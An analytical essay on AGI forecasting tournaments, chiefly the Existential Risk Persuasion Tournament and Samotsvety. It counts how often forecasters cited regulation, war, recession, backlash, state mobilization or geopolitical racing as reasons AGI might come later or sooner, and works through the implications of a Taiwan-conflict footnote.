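# What forecasters say could delay or speed up AGI: the reasons given in tournaments and forecasting teams

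## Who wrote these rationales, and what were they asked to predict?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Nobody has a settled theory of when it will arrive, so several organisations have asked groups of forecasters for dates and probabilities. A few of these groups have also published rationales, the written explanations that a forecaster or team gives for a number. Most of the reasoning is about technical questions, such as whether bigger models will keep improving or whether machine learning needs another breakthrough. But forecasters also write about "outside factors", which are political, military, economic and social events that could affect when AGI arrives. A law, a war, a recession or public hostility might delay it, while a government crash programme or a race between rival states might speed it up.

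The richest early collection of such rationales comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. It mainly covered threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change. The date of AGI was a side question, and participants often discussed it only to help answer another question, such as whether AI would kill everybody by 2100.

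### The forecasters

The XPT had 169 participants. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023, written jointly with FRI) gives the split as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These figures are probably swapped, since Hadshar's companion post on AI risk lists 88 superforecasters answering a single question.

"Superforecaster" is a label from the Good Judgment Project, the team that the psychologist Philip Tetlock led in earlier, government-funded tournaments. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* says the label went to the project's top 2% of forecasters, who scored 30–40% better than the whole field. They earned it on questions that mostly resolved within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, or whether protests would break out in some country. That record is useful for judging their forecasts about wars,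 laws and recessions, but it includes little about technology and nothing as far ahead as 2060. Hadshar gives the same caution, which applies to every superforecaster number below.

The experts are a less clearly defined group. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist and a research director at FRI, described how the institute found them. FRI wrote to people in academic labs, industry and think tanks and asked them to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who was an expert and in which field. Karger called the result a convenience sample. The experts also come from several fields, so an "expert" forecast about AI may come mostly from people who study something else. Of the 23 or 24 experts who gave a date for advanced AI, nine worked on AI.

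The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, specified a commitment of at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants were to produce forecasts and explanations that would change other people's minds.

### Four stages and a great deal of writing

Participants first made their forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters and experts into separate teams and asked everyone to revise their forecasts. Next, it merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and updated its own again if it learned something.

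Participants wrote more than five million words of reasoning and deliberation, according to Morris, who set out FRI's plans after the tournament. Each team also wrote a rationale for each question, summarising its members' main arguments, and FRI gave prizes for good ones. FRI staff then condensed the team rationales into lists of arguments, and Hadshar's posts include extracts from them, tagged by team and question.

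So the public could read a reason only if it was kept in two rounds of summary. If one forecaster mentioned a recession in week three and nobody replied, the summaries may well have left it out. If a factor is missing from the published extracts, that is only weak evidence that nobody thought of it. The quality of the debate also varied. Karger, who followed the exchanges as an administrator, told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

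Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither camp materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. Over the course of the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. There were only nine AI experts, so one or two people changing their minds could account for that increase.

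### Paying people for forecasts nobody can check

Tournaments normally pay forecasters for accuracy. FRI could do this for its short-range questions, and it set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. Such bonuses don't work for forecasts about 2100, so FRI used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will answer.

A small invented example shows the mechanics. FRI asks for the probability that some AI system will exist by 2050. Anna believes 60%. She also has to guess the median answer of the superforecasters and the median answer of the experts, neither of which she can see, and she guesses 25% and 45%. Ben believes 20% and guesses 20% for both groups. The true medians turn out to be 20% and 40%. If the penalty is the squared gap, summed over the two guesses, then

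- Anna's penalty is (0.25 − 0.20)² + (0.45 − 0.40)² = 0.005;
- Ben's penalty is (0.20 − 0.20)² + (0.20 − 0.40)² = 0.04.

Anna wins, and she can collect her prize the same week. Her private 60% never enters the calculation.

Asking forecasters to predict each other's answers can encourage them to think about 2050. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues this using a version in which two teams of proven forecasters each predict the other's median. If you know that the other team is careful and is trying to work out the right answer, your best guess at their answer is close to your best guess at the truth, and you can improve it by studying the question. This holds only if the organisers can rule out alternatives such as collusion or everybody settling on a lazy round number. It also depends on whose opinion you have to predict. Karger remarked in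 the interview that a sensible person guessing what a random passer-by thinks about a hard question might just say 50%.

There is some evidence that the method works on questions with known answers. Karger and coauthors split 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One group simply gave their opinions, another earned money for being right, and the third earned money for matching a set of superforecasters. Both paid groups were more accurate than the unpaid one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, adds that the group paid to match superforecasters worked as hard as the group paid for being right and was very slightly less accurate, by a margin too small to mean anything. The review also notes that the experiment was closer to scoring people against a stand-in for the truth than to reciprocal scoring proper. The experiment also used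 short-range questions, and nobody has shown that people who are better at guessing others' views of 2060 are more likely to be right about 2060.

In the XPT, superforecasters were better than experts at guessing other participants' views, though the two groups were equally good at guessing what experts thought. Hadshar traces the superforecasters' lead to their guesses about other superforecasters, a fairly small social circle who have spent years talking to each other. That is a reason not to treat their higher score as proof of better foresight.

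On the XPT's long-run questions about existential risk, FRI collected each person's own belief separately from their guesses about others' beliefs, and rewarded only the guesses. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the main figures in FRI's report are mostly the unrewarded beliefs. Hadshar describes the XPT forecasts as incentivised, which is true of the exercise as a whole but not of those beliefs.

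### The questions and the headline answers

Six XPT questions bear on when AGI might come, and on what might change the date.

Question 44 concerned "advanced AI". FRI asked when a single system would first meet four criteria, with the result publicly known:

1. It reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which the judges are trying to expose the machine.
2. It answers questions across diverse fields with high competence.
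3. It does the same on interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS.
4. It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

Question 51 left the definition to one man. FRI asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. Hadshar gives these medians:

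| Group | Advanced AI: median year (90% interval) | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 (2035–2120) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 (2029–2097) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 2046 (2029–2100) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The samples are small. About 30 superforecasters answered each question, and five AI experts answered the one about Bostrom. The intervals are also very wide, with the superforecasters' running from 2035 to 2120.

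The answers also shift considerably with the definition. FRI ran a survey after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, that defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave that a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert 25%. Yet the superforecasters who answered this survey had earlier put advanced AI at 2060. Part of the gap comes from the difference between passing four tests and replacing the workforce, but part looks like inconsistency. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, while about 38% agreed, in the same survey, that AGI would arise by the end of 2072.

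For questions 45 and 46, the forecasters predicted two inputs to AI training, the most computing power anyone would use to train a system (45) and the computing cost of the largest AI experiment (46). Outside factors such as a recession or a law would probably show up early in these figures, since they can cut a training budget long before they change the date of AGI. The superforecasters expected slow growth anyway. Their median for the largest experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, calculates from their forecasts for later years that they expected spending to double every 8.4 years. At that rate, spending would reach roughly $300 million by 2050. Many of them reached their numbers by estimating the current cost and applying a modest multiplier.

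These expectations affect the forecast date. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, had built a model of when the computing power to train "transformative" AI, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, would become affordable. Cotra assumed that spending would double every two and a half years and got a probability of about 46% by 2050. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for hardware prices, spending and efficiency into the same model, the probability fell to about 20%, and slower growth in spending accounted for more of the drop than any other input. The superforecasters had not endorsed Cotra's model, so the 20% is not their forecast, but the drop shows how much a timeline can depend on people's willingness to pay for training runs.

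Questions 3 and 4 were about the risk of AI causing a catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, while the AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%. These questions belong in a study of timing because teams had to argue first about whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time to do the damage. Some of their remarks on what might slow AI down appear under questions 3 and 4 and not under question 44.

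Forecasting in the XPT closed on 31 October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The rationales therefore record what careful people thought could delay or speed up AGI before the chatbot boom and the lawmaking and investment that followed it.

### Samotsvety and LEAP

Samotsvety is a small group of experienced forecasters who publish joint estimates. In January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, they updated their AGI forecast to dates much earlier than the XPT superforecasters had given. They count a system as AGI if it can pass an adversarial Turing test against a human from the top 5% who can consult experts.

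The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, is FRI's recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Morris had written that FRI hoped to run a standing panel like this after the XPT. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can record their reactions to events. The XPT ended in October 2022, so it has no reactions to anything that happened later.

The choice of test affects which outside factors are relevant. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* objected that an AI could pass the adversarial Turing test and still have no economic impact, perhaps because of regulation. A law that forbade companies to replace their staff with AI but left research alone would delay AGI under the labour-substitution definition in FRI's survey. Under Samotsvety's test or question 44, it would delay AGI only if the lost revenue reduced funding for further research.

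### Counting the reasons

To compare such different documents, we count mentions. A mention is one team or respondent citing one factor in one direction on one question. If a team brings up war three times in the same answer, we count one mention. If it brings up war again under another question, we count a second. There are four codes for delay and three for acceleration.

| Direction | Code | What falls under it |
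|---|---|---|
| Delay | Regulation or deliberate slowdown | Laws, treaties or developers' own decisions that hold AI development back |
| Delay | War | Fighting that stops or sets back research, supplies or funding |
| Delay | Economic downturn | A recession, a crash or a collapse in funding |
| Delay | Public backlash | Popular hostility to AI, such as protests or refusal to use it |
| Acceleration | State mobilization | A government directing money, people or industry into building AI |
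| Acceleration | Crisis-driven investment | A shock that leads firms or states to spend more on AI than they otherwise would |
| Acceleration | Geopolitical racing | Rival states hurrying for fear of falling behind |

Suppose a team wrote, "A war in East Asia could cut off advanced chips for years, though it might also push Washington to run AI as a wartime programme." This would count as one mention of war as a delay and one of state mobilization as an acceleration. The second code would instead be crisis-driven investment if the team had written only that a war would loosen budgets for AI, or geopolitical racing if it had written that each side would hurry to stay ahead of the other. These boundaries are a little artificial, since a real war might do all of this at once, but the codes are based on what the team wrote.

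The lists of what could delay or speed up AGI both exclude general catastrophe. Forecasters sometimes give a later date or a lower probability because humanity might be extinct by then, or because some unnamed disaster might set civilisation back. Such a disaster would delay everything, including AGI, so these rationales offer no view on how political or economic factors, such as regulation or war, affect AI in particular.

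Some statements resemble an outside factor but don't qualify as one. On questions 3 and 4, a team might argue that regulation will keep AI safe. That is a reason for lower risk, and it counts as a delay only if the team also expects regulation to make AI arrive later. A more common mistake is to code a limit on affordable spending as an economic downturn. Suppose a team argues that the cost of the largest training run cannot keep doubling, because within a few years it would exceed the whole budget of the richest company. This argument points to a later date, but the limit would exist even in a strong economy because it follows from the growth in training costs. The downturn code applies only when a team has in mind an event that may or may not happen, such as a recession that makes investors withdraw when companies could otherwise have easily afforded the next training run.

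## How often do outside factors appear in the XPT rationales?

Outside factors take up very little of the XPT reasoning that FRI has published. The extracts quote nine teams, numbered 336 to 344. Across all the AI questions, the quotes contain seven clear mentions of outside factors that would delay AI and three of factors that would speed it up. A single team made five of the seven mentions of delay.

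FRI's own summary looks more lopsided. In the post on timelines, Hadshar sorts the teams' arguments into reasons for earlier and later AI, with an entry for "external factors" on each side. The post lists one such factor for earlier AI, that wars may lead to AI arms races, and five for later AI: war, intentional slowdowns, a catastrophe with some other cause, economic downturns, and attacks on AI systems. This count may not reflect the forecasters' own views, because FRI wrote the labels and the quotations in the footnotes sometimes support them only loosely.

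### The quotations behind FRI's list

In its answer to question 45, on the most computing power anyone would use to train a system, Team 336 listed "Possible legislation or pushback against AI if fears mount about possible threat to humanity." This counts as one mention of regulation and one of public backlash, though the team didn't say who would push back. In answer to question 44, on the date of advanced AI, Team 344 said its members had considered an intentional slowdown as a reason for a later date. Neither team named a country or a bill, or estimated how long the delay would last.

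The teams wrote more about regulation on questions 3 and 4, which asked about catastrophe and extinction, but almost none of it concerns timing. According to the extracts in Hadshar's post on AI risk, the optimists in team 337 thought that regulation would develop if AI became dangerous, while the pessimists didn't seem to think regulation was possible. Both camps were arguing about whether AI would be safe. One member of team 341 came closer to predicting a delay, writing that the countries most attractive to AGI researchers might pass laws that discouraged their current work and steered them towards safer topics. It's unclear whether this counts as a delay, because such laws could slow the whole field or could move researchers to other projects without changing when AGI arrives.

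Team 339 wrote the only sentence about war on question 51, which asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The team suggested that wars "might have erupted halting progress", but added that the same reasoning could point to faster development through "arms race dynamics". Hadshar uses the sentence on both sides of the list, and it counts here as one mention of war as a delay and one of geopolitical racing as an acceleration. The team didn't say which effect would be larger.

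Team 341 made an unusual argument about attacks on AI systems on questions 3 and 4. It expected attackers, including nation states, criminals, crypto miners who want the computing power, and protesters, to slow the development of AGI and perhaps at times reverse it, because AI has so many weak points. (The team added "Butlerian Jihad?", after the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.) It also mentioned war or sabotage against an AGI housed in a server farm. The protesters would fit the backlash code and the war would fit the war code, but both mentions are doubtful because much of the passage describes threats to an AGI that is already running, which can't delay its arrival. Hadshar attributes the argument to the team under both questions, so each doubtful mention counts twice under the counting rule, even though the team probably wrote the passage only once.

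The footnote for the entry on economic downturns doesn't support it. It quotes team 343 on question 51, which speculates about "X-Risks, slow scientific progress, or the unknown theoretical impossibilities" that might keep AGI from happening. Hadshar uses the same sentence under two other entries, on unforeseen blockers and on catastrophes. Someone may have pasted in the wrong quotation, or the team's full rationale may mention a downturn in a line that FRI didn't quote. None of the quotations in the timelines post mentions a recession.

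The count excludes general catastrophe, which the teams mentioned about as often as regulation, war, downturn and backlash combined. Teams 338, 343 and 344 mentioned it on the two AGI questions, and teams 337 and 343 did so on a question about chip prices. That makes six mentions from four teams, or seven with team 344's vague reference to "events that could interrupt human progress". The four counted factors have seven clear mentions in total.

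FRI asked forecasters for a median date for advanced AI and a high-end date, the year by which they were 95% sure it would exist. Team 338's high-end forecast was "never". The team explained that a forecaster who believes humanity has more than a 5% chance of dying out before advanced AI exists can't name such a year. This argument doesn't affect the median, and probably few superforecasters accepted it. Their median probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, and their median high-end date for advanced AI was 2120.

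### War and recession appear under chip prices

The timelines post quotes little from the questions about the inputs to AI. In one of these, question 47, forecasters predicted the lowest price of a GFLOPS (a billion arithmetic operations per second) on a widely used processor by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar quotes the teams' answers in the post on Cotra's model. Three of the ten arguments listed there for higher prices concern outside events (war, global economic decline and catastrophe), a much larger share than on the other questions. Chips depend on a few factories and long supply chains, so it is easy to imagine a war or a slump disrupting them.

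Team 336 wrote that war, "especially over Taiwan", could raise prices or slow advancement. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips. The same team wrote that global economic decline could also slow advancement, the clearest reference to a recession in any of the extracts. Team 339 thought tensions over Taiwan might interrupt the fall in costs, because bringing semiconductor manufacturing back to the United States could take decades. Hadshar groups this with the argument about war, but tensions don't always lead to war, so it counts as a doubtful mention.

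In all of these mentions, the teams argued that chips would cost more or improve more slowly, but didn't say that AGI would therefore come later. That inference is reasonable, since the price of computing is one of the main inputs to Cotra's model. But a forecaster who thought AGI depended more on a new idea than on cheap chips could expect a war over Taiwan and still not change their date for AGI.

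Team 336 also discussed the COVID pandemic, which had raised the cost of hardware and electricity. The team expected greater efficiency and cheaper energy to bring costs down again. This fits none of the seven codes, because the team was predicting a recovery from an outside event, but it is one of the few places where forecasters judged how long the effects of a real disruption would last.

Team 337 reported that five of its eight forecasters on question 47 had relied on out-of-date figures, largely from a Wikipedia article that FRI had cited in the question. As a result, most of them predicted future prices worse than those manufacturers had already achieved. The team said this fully explained the wide spread in its 2024 forecasts, so the spread isn't evidence of disagreement about Taiwan.

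### The argument over training budgets

The accelerating factors appear mainly under question 46, on the computing cost of the largest AI experiment. Team 338 described a basic disagreement between forecasters with low estimates, who stayed close to current costs, and those with high estimates, who followed Cotra and expected spending to climb quickly until it reached a natural limit, such as a technology company's budget or the share of GDP that countries had spent on past megaprojects.

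Forecasters on the low side relied heavily on recent costs. Team 337 thought that the cost of training had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, with DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero and Google's language model PaLM in the same range. Team 341 said that the largest experiment of 2021 would have had to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to stay on the earlier trend, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had cost only $4.6 million. The team also cited a note by AI Impacts, a research group, to argue that the trend couldn't last, because by 2023 or 2024 it would reach $200 billion, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies. Team 338 made a similar point on question 45, where some of its members had assumed that spending would keep growing at its recent pace. Neither team was predicting a recession, so these arguments don't count as mentions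 of a downturn.

Other forecasters thought developers would have less reason to spend. Team 336 expected cheaper computing, better algorithms and the reuse of trained models to offset the growing size of AI systems, so that spending might level off or even fall after 2030. Teams 336 and 340 cited DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model, which suggested that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. If text was the scarce resource, buying more computing power would achieve less. Team 340 added that developers might switch to modular systems, whose parts they train separately, so total spending could rise a great deal while each experiment stayed small. It also noted a general view that a training run shouldn't last more than a few months, which might limit how much anyone could spend on one.

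Only one of the nine arguments that Hadshar lists for lower spending is clearly about an outside factor. Team 336 wrote that the days of "easy money" might be over, and that cost-cutting at Meta and Google could reduce spending on AI. This counts as a downturn, though a milder one than a crash, because the team was describing a change in the economy and not a permanent limit on what companies can afford. Cotra had made the same observation in August 2022, after a fall in the markets that hit technology companies especially hard, and concluded that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 had become "a little less likely". Team 340's argument is less clearly about an outside factor. Some of its members suspected that the recent spending had been partly for show, and that companies would soon see it as a mistake and stop. Funding would then collapse because of disappointing returns from AI itself,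 so it is doubtful that this argument counts.

Hadshar lists four arguments for higher spending. One is that AI would earn money that its developers could reinvest, and another is that wealthy competitors had strong incentives to build it. A third is that AI might speed up its own development, or the whole economy, so much that the usual limits on spending would no longer apply. The fourth, from team 337, includes one clear mention each of state mobilization and geopolitical racing. The team imagined a large public project or international collaboration on AI, comparable to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or to two scientific collaborations, the Large Hadron Collider and the ITER fusion reactor. It thought the chance of such a project eventually appearing was "not small", and gave great-power competition between China and the United States as another scenario.

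Two other remarks on question 46 come close to describing state mobilization. Team 339 wrote that by 2050 AI models would produce a large fraction of global GDP, so it would make sense for a state or a corporation to spend heavily on them. This is a doubtful example, because AI would already have transformed the economy before the state's money mattered. Forecasters in team 338 used the size of past government megaprojects to estimate how high spending could go, but they didn't say that a government would pay, so their remark doesn't count.

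### The count

The table combines the extracts from Hadshar's posts. Each entry gives the team and the question, so "336 (Q45)" is team 336 on question 45. The totals exclude doubtful mentions, which are in a separate column.

| Direction | Factor | Clear mentions in the timelines post | Clear mentions from the other posts | Clear total | Doubtful mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Regulation or deliberate slowdown | 336 (Q45), 344 (Q44) | None | 2 | 341 (Q4) |
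| Delay | War | 339 (Q51) | 336 (Q47) | 2 | 339 (Q47), 341 (Q3, Q4) |
| Delay | Economic downturn | None | 336 (Q46, Q47) | 2 | 340 (Q46) |
| Delay | Public backlash | 336 (Q45) | None | 1 | 341 (Q3, Q4) |
| Acceleration | State mobilization | None | 337 (Q46) | 1 | 339 (Q46) |
| Acceleration | Crisis-driven investment | None | None | 0 | None |
| Acceleration | Geopolitical racing | 339 (Q51) | 337 (Q46) | 2 | None |

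The timelines post alone has four mentions of delays and one of acceleration. Adding the other posts makes it seven to three, and adding the doubtful mentions makes it 14 to four. Delays outnumber accelerations in every count, but I wouldn't put much weight on the ratio.

Team 336 supplied five of the seven clear delays. Without that team, there would be two delays and three accelerations. It wrote much of its answer to question 47 in short phrases, so it could mention both a war and a recession in 18 words. A team that developed one argument at length would have fewer mentions counted, even if its members worried about war just as much. Counting teams instead of mentions narrows the gap to three teams with a clear delay and two with a clear acceleration. Most of the doubtful delays also come from one team, 341.

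The rationales for questions 44 and 51, the two that ask directly about AGI, contain only two clear causes of delay, an intentional slowdown (team 344) and a war (team 339), and one cause of acceleration, an arms race (team 339). Everything else concerns chips, computing power or budgets.

The forecasters mentioned a pandemic, a war over Taiwan and a global slump, and in each case the published reasoning is that the shock would make AI inputs more expensive or slow progress. No team described a shock that would lead companies or governments to invest more in AI than they otherwise would. Team 339's arms race comes closest, since it follows from a war, but the team was writing about rivals trying to outdo each other.

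A zero in the table may only reflect which quotations FRI chose. Both posts draw on the same nine teams in the same tournament, but the timelines post has no mentions of economic downturn or state mobilization, while the post on Cotra's model has two of economic downturn and one of state mobilization. The full rationales could easily contain more mentions of either, and perhaps some of crisis-driven investment as well.

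The forecasters also had limited time for any one question. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, complained that the organisers had spread the persuasion stages too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. In the comments under Hadshar's post on AI risk, where a reader quoted McCluskey's account, another participant recalled that only about a third of their group had joined the discussion at all. In groups like that, a factor may be missing only because nobody who cared about it was still writing.

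### Technical reasons fill most of the space

By the same counting rule, Hadshar quotes 25 mentions of a technical reason for later AI in the timelines post and four clear mentions of an outside one. For earlier AI, there are 13 technical mentions and one outside mention. The quotations behind the five outside mentions total just over 50 words.

By far the most common technical reason for delay was that developers couldn't reach AGI by making existing systems bigger. Seven of the nine teams raised it, with 11 mentions in total. Team 337's rationale included the view that current research was "a dead end for AGI" and that the field would need something better than deep learning, the method behind nearly all modern AI. Team 340 expected at least one paradigm change, and probably a few, and pointed out that nobody is good at predicting when scientific breakthroughs will happen. Some members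 of team 341 thought researchers would first have to understand human mental processes better.

Several teams doubted that one system could do everything question 44 required. Team 336 said developers probably wouldn't aim for exactly those four abilities, so the world might have to wait for a far more capable system that happened to have them all. Even then, its makers might not bother to show that it could play *Montezuma's Revenge*. As evidence against the general worry, the team cited DeepMind's Gato, a single model that could already handle a wide range of tasks. Team 343 compared AGI to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work. Others worried that systems would lack data to learn from, because most human behaviour has never been digitised.

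To argue for earlier AGI, the teams relied mostly on how impressive recent progress had been. They also argued that bigger models might be enough, or that quantum computers would provide much more computing power. The technical reasons therefore also lean towards delay, by about two to one, so the forecasters' tendency to list more obstacles than boosts wasn't confined to politics and economics.

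Outside factors had a small place in the rationales. Public backlash, for example, got one clear mention, the same number as the idea that we might be living in a simulation. Team 336 mentioned that idea, citing Bostrom, and suggested that whoever runs the simulation might want to stop us from building AGI.

### A mention can have no effect on the forecast

Team 344 wrote on question 51 that the most likely way for AGI not to arrive by 2050 was a catastrophe, unrelated to AI, that set humanity back by years or decades. Yet it gave AGI a 55% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 100% chance by 2050, which leaves no room for such a catastrophe. The forecaster may have rounded up from 99%, but even then the risk of catastrophe had almost no effect on the forecast.

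Team 337 stated more explicitly how much weight it gave to catastrophes when forecasting chip prices. It imagined a disaster that forced people back to mechanical computing or pen and paper, which would make a GFLOPS extraordinarily expensive. But its members put the probability of such catastrophes at around 5%, so the team concluded that only the most extreme price forecasts should change.

The same team's point about a Manhattan-style project is harder to assess because "not small" could mean many things, but the spending forecasts allow a rough check. Cotra had looked at the Manhattan and Apollo projects and assumed that spending on a single training run could eventually reach 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, or roughly $250 billion for the United States in 2022. The superforecasters' median forecasts imply about $300 million by 2050, around 800 times less. A median may not reflect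 an event that most forecasters consider unlikely, so this gap alone doesn't show that they dismissed the idea.

Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, calculated that the superforecasters expected spending to grow by between 6.4% and 11% a year from 2024 to 2050. The 11% comes from their high-end forecasts, the levels they saw only a 5% chance of exceeding. At that rate, spending grows about fifteenfold. Even if a training run cost $1 billion in 2024, its 2050 equivalent would cost only about $15 billion, far below the scale of a national megaproject. So the typical superforecaster either gave such a project less than a 5% chance, expected the money to go into many smaller experiments, or did not factor the idea into the forecast.

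This matters for the date because spending growth has a strong effect in models of AI progress. Epoch, a research group, had built a model of when transformative AI would arrive, using spending growth of 34% to 91% a year, extrapolated from the historical record. When Hadshar replaced Epoch's figures for spending and algorithmic progress with the superforecasters', the model's median date moved from 2036 to 2065. The slower growth in spending contributed more to that shift than any other change. The superforecasters probably wouldn't have accepted the model's other assumptions, but anyone who did, and who raised the spending forecast because of team 337's public project, would have had to predict transformative AI sooner.

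## What did Samotsvety and other small teams say?

The XPT teams said wars, laws and recessions could shift the date of AGI, but didn't estimate by how much. Samotsvety published much less reasoning, but it gave a number for one outside factor, a Chinese attack on Taiwan. With a little algebra, we can use that number to roughly estimate the delay.

### Two forecasts from Samotsvety

In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, 11 members of Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. Their answers to the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%. Eli Lifland, a co-founder, dropped the highest and lowest answers, averaged the rest, and published the numbers without rationales because the forecasters had no time to write any.

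The FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had asked for these forecasts and supplied the definition of AGI. FRI used nearly the same labour-substitution definition in its survey after the XPT. The median superforecaster in that survey gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, while Samotsvety gave it more than twice that chance of arriving in less than half the time.

The gap may be due to who joined the group. Lifland acknowledged that Samotsvety had recruited some strong forecasters through social connections, which tilted it towards effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. But the five forecasters who hadn't been heavily involved in the movement before joining gave similar answers, a 26% chance within the next 20 years and a 77% chance by 2100.

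The second forecast came in January 2023, when Epoch requested an update for its review of AI timelines. Eight members submitted forecasts, this time using the adversarial Turing test to define AGI. On average they gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Six of them put their median date between 2034 and 2039, and the other two chose 2050 and 2060. David Atkinson, who was working on Epoch's review, combined the same eight forecasts differently and got 28%, 59% and 89%.

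Hadshar compares Samotsvety's 31% for 2030 with the XPT superforecasters' 1%, but Samotsvety was forecasting a Turing test and the superforecasters were forecasting a statement by Nick Bostrom. Superforecasters have since moved closer to Samotsvety's view. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it arrives.

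### What changed between September and January

*Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* described the group's September numbers as "a bit lower" than the new ones, but the change was quite large, from 32% by 2042 to roughly 50% by 2041. The definition had also changed, so a forecaster who thought AI would pass a Turing test well before it could replace human workers would have given a higher number in January without changing their mind.

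The group gave three reasons for the change. Its members had had more time to think about the arguments. They had also spent time using the latest AI systems and watching other people build products on them. Finally, they had seen that Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI.

The third explanation was a change of method. The group as a whole now relied more on imagining AI progress year by year and asking how likely a slowdown was, or a war between China and Taiwan. Some members still gave weight to formulas such as Laplace's law, which estimates the chance of success next year from the number of years people have tried and failed.

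The war counts as a clear mention of a delaying factor because the group said in a footnote that AGI was more likely without trouble over Taiwan. The slowdown would delay AGI by definition, but it is a doubtful mention because the group didn't say whether governments, developers, investors or technical problems would cause it. Only a slowdown that governments or developers chose would fit the code for regulation or deliberate slowdown.

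Microsoft's investment in OpenAI doesn't fit any of the codes for acceleration. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two months earlier, and Microsoft was putting more money into a partner whose product looked promising. The group mentioned no shock behind the investment, so it counts as ordinary rather than crisis-driven. The forecasters also seem to have treated the investment talks mainly as a sign of how well AI was doing.

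Samotsvety mentioned two possible delays while explaining why its forecast had moved earlier. It probably did so because its method had changed. Laplace's law has no input for a war over Taiwan, so a forecaster who relies on it never has to mention one. Thinking through the next ten years one at a time, however, requires a forecaster to ask what could go wrong in each. Forecasters may therefore name more delays as their reasoning becomes more detailed, even as they become more confident that AGI is near.

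The group didn't link its reasons to individual forecasts, so the member who chose 2060 may have expected a war or may simply have thought that AGI was hard to build. Two members did explain why they gave no date by which they were 90% sure of AGI. Each thought there was a 10–20% chance that a catastrophe would prevent it from ever arriving. One of them added that such catastrophes become more likely as people use advanced AI, for example in the command of nuclear weapons. The count excludes these because they are general catastrophes.

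### What the Taiwan footnote implies

In a footnote to its 31% forecast for 2030, Samotsvety wrote that the number "depends significantly" on whether China blockades or invades Taiwan, and that AGI is "roughly 20% more likely" if it does neither. The group called the estimate highly uncertain.

"20% more likely" could mean several things, and one way to choose between them is to see which are consistent with the rest of the forecast. Let

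- p be the overall chance of AGI by 2030, which is 31%;
- t be the chance of trouble over Taiwan;
- a be the chance of AGI by 2030 without trouble;
- b be the chance of AGI by 2030 with trouble.

The overall chance has to be the weighted average of the other two:

p = (1 − t) × a + t × b

Rearranging gives the chance of AGI if there is trouble:

b = [p − (1 − t) × a] / t

A probability can't be negative, so (1 − t) × a can't exceed p. Therefore, t must be at least 1 − p/a.

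The most natural reading is that the chance of AGI without trouble (a) is a fifth higher than the overall chance of 31%, which makes it 1.2 × 31%, or about 37%. The chance of trouble (t) must then be at least 1 − 1/1.2, or one in six. This minimum is the same with Atkinson's 28%, because the overall chance cancels out. If the chance of trouble is 25%, the chance of AGI with trouble (b) is (0.31 − 0.75 × 0.372) / 0.25, or about 12%.

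The group might instead have meant 20 percentage points. In that case a is 51%, and t must be at least 1 − 0.31/0.51, or 39%. If t were lower, the overall chance of AGI by 2030 would be above 31% even if trouble made AGI by then impossible.

The group may instead have been comparing a world without trouble to a world with it, so that a = 1.2 × b. This reading is coherent for any value of t, but it makes Taiwan matter much less.

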